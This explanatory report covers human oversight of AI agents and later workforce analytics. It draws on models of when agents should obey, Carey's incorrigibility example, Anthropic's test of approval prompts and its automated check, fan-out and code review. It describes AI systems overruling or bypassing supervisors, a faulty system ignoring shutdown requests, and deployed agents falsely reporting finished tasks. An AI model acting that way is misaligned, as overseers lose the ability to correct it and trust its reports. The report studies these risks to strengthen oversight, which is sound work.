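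Milli and colleagues prove that, if the system's model of the person is correct, the best policy of this kind does at least as well on average in every round as blind obedience. The two policies are the same only if the person never errs. The system can therefore do better than her orders only by sometimes disobeying them. The more error-prone she is, the more the system can eventually gain by using its own estimate, but it also learns more slowly because her orders are less reliable evidence.

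The case for letting capable agents overrule their managers depends on the agents having an accurate model of what the managers care about. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the system's model left out some properties of actions that mattered to the person. These systems obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than if they had obeyed blindly. Suppose the complaints agent's model covers cost, speed and customer satisfaction but not product safety. An order to telephone every customer whose oven smells of burning would look to the agent like an expensive mistake, and it might not obey.

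Adding irrelevant properties to the model was much less harmful than leaving out relevant ones. It made the systems more obedient at first, but they still reached the full advantage in the end. Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing properties. The system obeys the first several orders, ten in their simulation, and checks whether its model can explain each one on its own. If the model often cannot, it is probably missing a property, and the system should keep obeying. The researchers conclude that systems should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

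### When the system's model is wrong

A system with a wrong model may also misjudge whether review is worth having. Suppose the agent in the worked example estimates that 1% of its changes are bad, when the true figure is 20%. It calculates that the weak reviewer lowers the average from 9.6 to 9.3, so it has a reason to bypass her. In fact, she raises the average from 2 to 2.6.

Carey (2017) makes this objection to the off-switch game in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In his example, a system chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which outcome will occur and can advise the system. With probability 0.9, the system has the right values. With probability 0.1, a programmer has put a plus sign where there should be a minus, and the system values the risky option at 2 or +54. A system with this fault always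 takes the risky option, whatever the person advises. The fault and the bad outcome coincide with probability 0.05, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2, so no advice would make the system worth running.

Giving the person a way to request a shutdown does not help, because the faulty system is sure that continuing is better. The off-switch argument relies on the system being uncertain about this, and a programming error can remove that uncertainty. If the system must instead shut down whenever the person tells it to, she can order the safe option and stop the system if it heads for the risky one, which gives an expected value of 0.9. This still fails if the system can find a way to proceed that gives nobody the chance to stop it.

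Carey argues that developers should look for shutdown mechanisms that depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified component. This seems right because, as he says, people most need an off switch when everything else has gone wrong, including the system's estimate of what they want. A reviewer's power to stop an agent should therefore not depend on whether the agent considers her useful.

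### When the system knows things the person does not

The off-switch game assumes that the person has all the relevant knowledge, but a capable agent often knows much that its supervisor does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a version in which each side sees only part of the situation.

In the paper's main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that is equally likely to suit version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code has a payoff of 0, and running it has the payoffs below.

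| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to answer without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0 the average payoff from running the code is −1, so she says no. On version 2.0 it is +2, so she says yes. Always asking is worth 1 on average. Both are better off if the assistant runs old code without asking, since the worst result is a harmless failure, and asks only about new code. This raises the average to 7/4, even though the assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person.

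Garber and colleagues prove that if either the supervisor or the agent knows everything relevant that the other knows, that party can make all the decisions without any loss. In their model, even a careful supervisor therefore adds nothing unless she knows something the agent doesn't. A single important fact may be enough for her to add a lot, so her overall ability matters less than whether she has knowledge the agent lacks.

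If the agent could tell the supervisor everything it knew, she could safely decide alone. But an agent that has read thousands of messages can rarely convey what it knows in a form that a person has time to absorb. In some of these games, giving the supervisor more information leads the best-performing system to consult her less often, and allowing limited communication between them can do the same. The model assumes that the agent and the supervisor want the same thing and that the supervisor makes no mistakes, so it does not show that a real agent should decide for itself when to ask.

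### Formal and real authority

In all these models, the person decides on each proposal she sees. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain why a person who holds all the decision rights may sensibly decide very little.

In their model, a principal and an agent consider several projects that look alike. Some would do serious harm, so nobody wants to pick one at random. Both try to learn what the projects are worth, and the principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. The principal has formal authority and can overrule any proposal. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent is informed, it proposes its own favourite, and she accepts because any choice of her own would probably be worse.

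The agent therefore has real authority in a share (1 − E)e of cases. If the principal has time to understand one proposal in ten (E = 0.1) and the agent nearly always does the necessary research (e = 0.95), that share is 85.5%.

| What happens | Probability | With E = 0.1, e = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal is informed and chooses | E | 10% |
| Only the agent is informed, and its proposal goes through | (1 − E)e | about 86% |
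| Neither is informed, and nothing happens | (1 − E)(1 − e) | about 4% |

The principal keeps all her formal rights, but the agent decides about 86% of the cases. A board that approves its agent's annual plan in ten minutes is in much the same position. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction between holding the right to decide and actually deciding to AI systems that advise managers.

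How much this matters depends on *congruence*, or how far the principal and agent want the same things. If the principal's favourite project is worth B to her, the agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is at most 1. Her expected benefit, before subtracting the cost of her effort, is EB + (1 − E)eαB. With the figures above, the agent decides equally often whatever the value of α, but the principal gets about 91% of B when α = 0.95 and only about 36% when α = 0.3.

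Congruence also affects how much effort the principal puts into checking. In the model, the marginal value of her effort is (1 − αe)B. With α at 0.95, this is about 53% of B if the agent is informed half the time and about 10% if the agent is informed 95% of the time. A principal who weighs her time sensibly will therefore check a better-informed agent less, even if she is neither lazy nor overawed by the technology. Supervising many agents or having to decide quickly lowers E further.

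Human subordinates show more initiative when their manager interferes less, because people put less effort into proposals that may be overruled. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should give its managers slightly more subordinates than they can handle, because an overloaded manager cannot interfere much. An AI agent presumably needs no such encouragement, so overloading its supervisor has only the drawback that the supervisor knows too little. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper, treats it as an open question how many agents one expert can oversee reliably without excessive fatigue.

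Accepting every proposal is sensible in the model only because the agent's favourite project always does the principal some good. That assumption fails if one proposal in a hundred could lose €3 million. Aghion and Tirole consider a variant in which one of the agent's possible proposals would harm the principal. If the agent can give her verifiable evidence, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled out the harmful project. This is a good way for a board that cannot follow every detail to use its formal authority. It can insist on proof that the plan will not delete customer records, and it need not redo the agent's analysis to do so. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a similar standard for meaningful approval, under which the person must be able to inspect evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate.

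### What experiments on people and AI have found

These models show what a supervisor could add. Finding out whether people do add it takes experiments, and there are now hundreds. They usually measure how well people do a task alone and with AI help. Some also measure how well the AI does alone, and only these can show whether the person improved on the AI.

A person can benefit from an AI system while making its results worse. Suppose a person classifies 70% of complaints correctly, an AI system 90%, and the two together 80%. The combination is ten percentage points more accurate than the person alone, but ten points less accurate than the AI alone. Researchers call the improvement over the person alone *augmentation*, and use *synergy* only when the combination does better than either alone.

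A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages as a multiple of the typical spread of individual results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the meta-analysis found combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were stronger than the AI, but fell 0.54 below the AI alone where the AI was stronger.

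That is consistent with the models, but most of the AI systems were simple classifiers rather than modern language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses came in decision-making tasks, while people and AI together did better at creating content. The meta-analysis found no overall loss or gain when it counted only studies from 2022 and 2023. It was reasonable to wonder whether the losses would disappear with better AI.

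So far, combinations of people and generative AI have on average done worse than the better of the two alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the earlier meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. By late October it covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis. Combinations outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, combinations fell short of the better partner by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out the eight most unusual of the 54 experiments behind that figure reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

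*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists some of the ways a person can make a stronger system's decisions worse: rejecting correct advice they do not understand, accepting wrong advice because it looks authoritative, and no longer paying attention after a run of good answers. An experiment by Liu and colleagues (2021), described in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether people would do better on unfamiliar cases, where AI systems are more likely to fail. On three difficult tasks with examples unlike the AI's training data, people and AI together did not beat the AI alone.

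Dividing the work between people and AI seems to help. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This fits Garber and colleagues' result that a supervisor adds most when her knowledge differs from the system's. The *AutoAnalysis* finding is only a correlation, and the studies that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments to test it.

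The average shortfall of 0.35 needs similar caution, because results varied so widely between experiments that it is a poor forecast for any particular workplace. The comparison also slightly overstates the shortfall, since picking the better of two noisy averages after seeing the results tends to favour whichever had more luck. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so the newest models are probably under-represented. The human checks on the AI agents' work were small, and the researchers did them themselves.

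The kind of task tested is a more serious limitation when applying these results to the oversight of agents. Most of the experiments compare average performance on ordinary tasks, which corresponds to the middle column of the worked example, where a weak reviewer blocks more value than she saves. They provide little evidence of how often people would catch the rare action that costs €3 million. To measure that, researchers have to plant dangerous actions in an agent's work and count how many the supervisors stop.

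## How people supervise the actions of AI agents, and how well

Anthropic has tested people supervising its coding agent, Claude Code. Until August 2026, the agent's default settings required users to approve each action, so many people have supervised it, usually while trying to get something else done.

### Approving one action at a time

The user sees a prompt with the command that the agent proposes to run. She can approve it, reject it, or approve it and tell the agent not to ask about such commands again.

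Suppose the complaints agent asks to run a command that clears duplicate customer records. To judge the request, the clerk has to know which records the command would match, whether a backup exists and how the step fits the agent's plan. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this information is scattered across the agent's written reasoning, its plan, the tools it picks and its exchanges with other agents, and that it appears faster than anybody can read it. Asking the agent may not settle these questions, because agents sometimes give reasons that did not drive their actions or write reports that conceal a failure.

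Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval. A plan comes up once and describes what users are about to get, so they can compare it with what they wanted. Commands come up dozens of times and take technical knowledge to read, and many users have more or less stopped reading them. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules approving some commands in advance, nearly always broad enough to cover almost anything. By then, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

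Users who approve 97% of an agent's commands may still be reviewing them carefully. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. Finding out whether users notice the dangerous commands requires knowing which ones they are.

Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if approved. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, the same catch rate as the weak reviewer in the earlier worked example. A classifier that automatically assesses each action before it runs blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports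 how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the rest of the table is calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both a tester and the check to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check stopped alone. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed. This fits Garber and colleagues' result that a supervisor adds value by knowing things the system does not. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they probably knew little that the check did not.

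Testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Part of the drop may be because the testers who got through more than 50 prompts had clicked quickly all along.

Anthropic published these figures to justify a product change. In August it made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans, and it advertises that business users who work this way ship about 25% more code changes. The testers also weren't risking anything of their own. A developer whose own database was at risk might check more carefully, although she would also be more absorbed in her task.

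Data from real sessions also favour the automated check. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users had chosen their own settings, flagged sessions are unusual, and a model graded the harm. The rate in another workplace may well differ from 13.6%, but the gap between 14% and 89% is so wide that the testers' lack of a stake is unlikely to explain all of it.

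### From approving to watching

People change how they supervise AI agents as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping.

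People who trust the agent more also interrupt it more. A user who approves each step can correct the agent at the next prompt, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she moves from approving steps (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent as it runs (being "on the loop"), interrupting becomes her main way to correct it.

Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, stressing that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Even experienced users interrupt only about 9% of turns. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the largest share, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%,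 Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Many of these interruptions look like the ordinary running of a project and have little to do with catching dangerous commands.

The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps if it asks at the right moments, but an agent that is confident and wrong will not ask, and Anthropic acknowledges that its agent may not stop at the right moments.

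Among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex tasks. Supervision therefore seems to be less common on complex tasks, where mistakes are harder to see. Both percentages are upper bounds, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

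Anthropic concludes that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anything safer, and that it matters more whether they can step in when needed. The test with planted commands supports the first claim. The second remains open because the study counted interruptions but could not count the times a user should have interrupted and did not. The study also covers mostly software, where the user can run the code to see whether it works, a check that isn't available for an answer to a customer about her legal rights.

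### Why overseers get worse at the job

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a system does by itself, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need to take over, even though the cases left for them are the rare and difficult ones. She called these problems the ironies of automation. Mitchell and colleagues, who write that "oversight degrades the overseer", argue that the same problems now apply to AI agents.

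*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little scrutiny, can set in within an hour. A clerk who has approved 50 sound refunds has learned that careful reading rarely changes the decision. The fall from 17% to 5% within a session fits this explanation, but tiredness would produce the same fall. A related bias, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view.

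An overseer can also lose track of what is going on. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, use the standard concept of *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next, in three levels. A clerk who comes back to the complaints agent after an hour can read its latest command and still not realise that it has moved from a test copy of the customer database to the real one. A heavy workload reduces situation awareness, but so does a light one, because people get bored.

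Skill fades more slowly. A clerk who no longer answers complaints gradually forgets what makes a good answer, and a new clerk may never learn. Experts are also at risk, particularly just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer has an agent write in an unfamiliar language. Mitchell and colleagues also describe how developers using coding agents take shortcuts by assuming that the agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

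These lapses could also affect how agents behave, because developers often train and evaluate models on users' reactions. If a tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly, training on her approvals will reward confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thought.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper that draws on other people's studies, and they ran no experiments. Research on earlier automation has long found that people monitor machines badly over long stretches. The evidence that AI use erodes people's skills over the years is newer and thinner. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite measured brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI help, a task quite different from supervising an agent.

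Some critics argue that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives users pages to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise steps in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The February data partly support the critics, since experienced users changed how they supervised agents. Other critics expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, but explanations can be wrong, and reading them takes the attention that has lapsed.

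### Proposed remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies of six kinds, some for developers to build and others for the companies that use agents.

| Remedy | Example for the complaints agent's overseer |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | She records her own decision on a refund before she sees the agent's |
| Fewer, better-chosen decisions | The agent presents related changes together, after an automatic check of the routine points |
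| Monitoring of the oversight | Her manager plants known errors and counts how many she catches |
| Training | She answers some complaints without AI every week |
| Workload | She takes fixed breaks and swaps tasks with colleagues |
| Role design | Her pay does not depend on how many cases she clears |

The paper tests none of these remedies. It proposes two new monitoring methods. The first tracks whether an overseer asks for more information as the stakes rise, and the second tracks whether the agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as the overseer tires. The other remedies and the evidence for them come mainly from research on earlier automation and on how people use computers, rather than on supervising agents.

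Anthropic's figures are relevant to three of the ideas, and include a direct test of one of them, automatic checks. They also show that planted errors are useful for measurement, because they exposed a weakness that the approval rate could not. Mitchell and colleagues also propose that a missed error should trigger a break or retraining, which the study did not try. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones, but this comparison is loose, since users may reject a plan simply because they have changed their minds.

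Some remedies have drawbacks. Recording how long an overseer looks at each case is workplace surveillance, and her employer could use the record in her next appraisal. If she knows she is being timed, she can leave a case open without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. Breaks, rotation and planted errors are probably the most promising remedies, because they do not require an overseer to notice that her own judgement is slipping.

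### How many agents one person can supervise

An overseer who looks at each agent for longer has less time for the others. Robotics researchers had to deal with this problem early, because they wanted one person to run several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, and Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, called the number of robots that one person can operate at once the *fan-out*. In the form that Cummings and Mitchell give,

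fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to bring its performance back to that level. For an AI agent, interaction time is roughly how long each check takes.

If an agent can run for 20 minutes and a check takes 4, the overseer can check five other agents while the first one runs, so she can supervise six in all. If better agents can run for 60 minutes but each check takes 20, because there is much more work to read, she can supervise only four (60 / 20 + 1), even though each agent needs attention less often.

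Even these numbers are too high in practice. With six agents, she spends all 24 minutes of every cycle checking. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay below that limit, she could supervise only four agents in the first case and two in the second.

Agents also have to wait. Two may need her at the same moment, or she may not notice that one of them is in trouble. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time, WT, to the time that each check takes:

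fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

With an average wait of 4 minutes, the limit in the first example falls from 6 to 3.5. In their simulation, where each person supervised four drones, including waiting times lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because of lost situation awareness. Capacity fell by 36% even when the drones were highly automated and the operator handled only exceptions. These percentages are specific to that simulation. Waiting causes only delay if an agent stops safely until somebody answers, but an agent that keeps working unsupervised can do damage in the meantime.

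Neglect time is partly a guess. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long the person thinks it can, and finds that the two most common earlier models overestimate fan-out. An overseer who checks every hour on agents that start to go wrong after 20 minutes will appear to be supervising many agents, but won't see their errors until the next check.

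### What happened to code review at one company

Software companies give an idea of what happens when output grows faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it goes into the product.

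Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
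| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers had a fixed amount of attention to give, and most of the extra work got little of it.

Quality did not visibly suffer. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but claim nothing stronger, because their measures miss many defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. The automated reviews may have replaced the human ones well, or the human ones may never have caught much. Any damage may also take longer to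 appear. The study cannot show which of these explanations is right, because it covers one unusually AI-friendly company where developers chose for themselves when to start using the tools.

Human review of code has also declined outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI projects. Pull requests with traceable AI involvement typically got a human review less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Human comments per thousand changed lines fell for both groups. Reduced attention is a likely reason, according to the paper, though cleaner code could also explain the drop.

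*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp of developers that sees human review as the obstacle to faster development, and another that wants people to remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM has gone furthest toward removing human review. Its instructions to its agents include the sentence "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

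### The rising relative cost of checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the same squeeze across the economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because it depends on human time and on how long people must wait to see whether something worked.

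When agents make work cheaper, review accounts for more of the total cost, so companies are more tempted to skip it. Suppose a careful review of a new help page costs €20. If an employee writes the page for €40, skipping the review saves a third of the total. If an agent writes it for €4, skipping the review saves 83%, and at €0.40 it saves 98%. At that lowest price, a competitor that reviews nothing could produce about 50 pages for the cost of one reviewed page. If customers bear most of the harm from a bad page, the company has little financial reason to keep reviewing. Catalini and colleagues call work that is cheap to automate and too expensive to verify the "runaway risk zone".

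They also expect a shortage of people who can check AI agents' work. Professionals learn to recognise bad work by doing junior work, which is often the first to be automated. Senior experts also turn what they know into training data for the systems that will replace them. If there is a shortage, verification could become more expensive just as companies need more of it.

This argument is theoretical and depends heavily on the assumption that verification stays expensive. That is plausible for a business strategy whose results take years to appear, but less so for software, where developers can rerun a test on every new version, or for a refund, which a clerk can check against the order in seconds. Catalini and colleagues themselves observe that AI spread first in areas where people could check the output quickly. The flat reversal rate at the company in He and colleagues' study gives no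 sign of the hidden damage that the model predicts, but that rate could not have revealed most kinds of hidden damage.

### Setting the rules beforehand

If nobody can check every action, an overseer can spend more of her effort before and after the agent works. This is the idea behind anticipatory oversight and the normative agenda that Baum and colleagues propose.

An agenda normally states the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, what it should weigh when the rules give no clear answer, and when it should escalate. For example, the head of the research group might write that her secretary agent should handle her correspondence promptly and protect her time for research. It may schedule and decline meetings but may not send out unpublished manuscripts. When the rules give no clear answer, it should consider the group's standing with its collaborators. It must refer to her any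 message that involves a complaint and any case where it is unsure whom it is writing to. She can test a draft of the agenda on simulated messages before the agent uses it on real ones.

While the agent works, several mechanisms have to keep it to the agenda. The developer can train the model to follow such instructions, the agent's own software can withhold certain tools, and outside systems can add limits, such as a mail server that blocks attachments from a confidential folder. Baum and colleagues consider these mechanisms complementary. If no available mechanism can enforce an agenda, it records what people want from the agent but doesn't ensure that the agent complies.

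When she sees in the week's log that the agent has mostly turned away students, she can add mentoring to the agenda, perhaps with a rule that the agent must ask before it declines a third student in one week. Inspecting the log can also reveal conflicts she has not yet resolved, and it gives the students something specific to object to. Some reviews can follow each working session, and others can cover several months to find patterns.

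The four possible failures are in specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and more careful writing would prevent only the first. Even if the user includes mentoring in her instructions, the software might store it as a fixed rank for students and lose the reason for it, so that the agent cannot tell an urgent request from a trivial one. Inspection might fail because the system produces a million justifications, too many for anyone to read. Baum and colleagues cite a study of deployed agents in which some reported finishing a task that they had not finished. An inspector should therefore check records of what happened in the mail system as well as the agent's account.

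One objection is that this method creates an illusion of control, since a company can produce a well-written agenda, a schedule of inspections and a file of revisions without affecting what the agent does. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and think their requirements make an empty exercise easier to recognise but do not claim to prevent one. They also admit that the method takes a lot of the principal's time and will fail if her employer does not give her any.

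The evidence on approvals seems to strengthen the objection. Reading a log is also a form of review, and a person who has read 40 uneventful logs may well skim the next. Anticipatory oversight does let a reviewer read when she is rested and look for patterns that no single prompt would show. But Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical account, and do not test whether people catch more problems this way. A company could run its own simple tests by changing a rule to see whether the agent's behaviour changes, and by planting a breach in the log to see whether anyone finds it. Baum and colleagues conclude that a company should put off using an agent for high-risk work if the agent cannot be made to follow an agenda or its record cannot be inspected.

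### Automated checks and who checks them

An automated check does not get tired, and in Anthropic's test it stopped more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. It is still only a partial substitute for them, because a check with the same performance would let through about 110 of every 1,000 such commands. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tried the check on harmful actions designed to expose its weaknesses. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. Neither figure estimates the miss rate in ordinary use, because the actions were meant to be difficult to catch.

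Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This makes sense if the reviewers have information about those systems that the check lacks. But even early in a session, the testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands, so sending people fewer prompts will probably not be enough. The few remaining reviews need someone who knows the system and has time to investigate. Claude Code also returns to manual approvals when the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The user then takes over when something unusual is happening, after a long period with little to do, much as Bainbridge described.

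An AI checker also needs checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI gives false confidence when both have the same blind spots. Two models trained on similar data may overlook the same danger, and a third would then add little. A checker is more useful if it has different information. Anthropic improved its own checker mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether the destination for an agent's code is public or private.

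People can test a checker as Anthropic tested people, by planting harmful actions for it to catch. If it stops all of 300 planted actions, its miss rate for actions of that kind is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Reading a sample of what it allowed is much slower. If one allowed action in 10,000 is harmful, a person who reads 200 a week will see about one harmful action a year, and may not recognise it. However, planted actions cover only dangers that somebody has thought of.

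Some limits do not depend on a checker's judgement. If the payment system refuses any refund above €150, the cap holds even if the agent requests a larger one, the check passes it and a tired clerk approves it. Such a cap is close to the small, verified component that Carey wanted for shutdown mechanisms. The cap will not stop a €140 refund to somebody who never bought an oven, so the company also needs a check that compares refunds with orders.

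## How employers use AI to find patterns in workforce data

A clerk can check a refund against an order in seconds, but if a system predicts that an employee will resign within six months, nobody can check the prediction until the six months are over. By then her manager may have acted on it by raising her pay or passing her over for promotion.

Such predictions are part of *workforce analytics* (also called people analytics), the statistical analysis of data about employees and applicants to inform decisions. The AI usually only finds a pattern in personnel records, activity logs or survey answers, and a manager or a human resources (HR) specialist is supposed to decide what to do about it.

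### What employers use, and how widely

Survey estimates of the use of such tools range from 17% to 90%, mostly because the surveys measure different things. Using AI in HR can mean having a language model polish job advertisements or scoring every employee's chance of resigning, but only the second involves predicting something about a person.

SHRM, an American association for HR professionals, surveyed its own research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of those surveyed, 39% said their HR function already used AI, and another 7% expected it to start in 2026. Among employers with at least 5,000 staff, 60% already used AI in HR. Recruiting was the most common area, at 27%, mostly for routine tasks such as extracting details from CVs and scheduling interviews.

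McKinsey's *HR-Monitor 2026* (Kirchherr, Eloot and colleagues, 2026), which counted HR processes instead of employers, reports that AI was in regular operation in 28% of processes and on trial in another 37%. The share in regular operation was 43% in China, 39% in the United Kingdom, 37% in the United States and 23% in continental Europe. Administration again ranked highest, with time and absence management at 33%.

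In HR.com's *State of People Analytics 2025-26* (2025), 35% of respondents said their organisation used AI to write narratives and other communications, 30% to analyse text such as comments and interview notes, 17% to predict attrition, performance or risk, and 15% for workforce planning. The sample was only 201 people, so the 17% figure for prediction represents about 34 of them. Even if HR.com had drawn them at random, the true figure could be anywhere between about 12% and 22%.

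The highest figures come from an employer survey on *algorithmic management*, the use of software to automate or support managers' tasks. According to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of American managers said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average was 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and the figure was 40% in Japan. But the tools need not involve AI, and they include ordinary software for scheduling shifts and recording working time.

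| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRM | 1,908 HR professionals (1,722 according to its methodology) | HR functions that use any AI | 39% |
| Kirchherr and colleagues | 1,303 HR professionals in ten countries | HR processes with AI in regular operation | 28% |
| *State of People Analytics 2025-26* | 201 HR professionals, mostly in the US | Organisations that use AI to predict attrition, performance or risk | 17% |
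| OECD | More than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries | Firms with at least one algorithmic management tool, AI or not | 40–90% |

Some AI use is missing from official counts. EAPM (2026), a people management association, surveyed 327 European HR professionals and found that 43% of HR departments used AI informally, with individuals experimenting on their own. Such use can include analysing workforce data, as when an HR officer pastes a spreadsheet of staff comments into a chatbot, even if her employer has never bought a tool for it.

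### Predicting who will leave

Predicting resignations is one of the easier uses to evaluate, because employers record who left and when. Most models use *supervised learning*, in which an algorithm learns from past cases whose outcome is known. Nearly all of the 52 studies covered by *A decade of research on machine learning techniques for predicting employee turnover* took this approach.

*Predicting physician departure with machine learning on EHR use patterns* (Lopez, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes such a model in detail. The data came from a large network of outpatient practices in the north-eastern United States, where 44 of 319 physicians left between July 2018 and May 2021. The electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which physicians read and write patients' notes, and it logs how long they spend on each activity.

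The researchers made one row of data for each physician in each month, 9,928 rows in all. Each row included the physician's age group, specialty and length of service, the time spent on notes, orders and the message inbox, and figures such as the share of appointments filled. They labelled each row by whether the physician left within the next six months. They excluded physicians whom the network had dismissed, and set aside some of the others to test the finished model.

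The algorithm then built a series of small decision trees. One tree might check whether a physician joined less than five years ago and whether most of her appointments are filled, and adjust her estimated risk to match. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The result is a monthly risk score for each physician, with an estimate of how much each item of data raised or lowered it.

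A score becomes a flag only when somebody chooses a threshold. Lopez and colleagues chose the one with the highest value of Youden's J, which is

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

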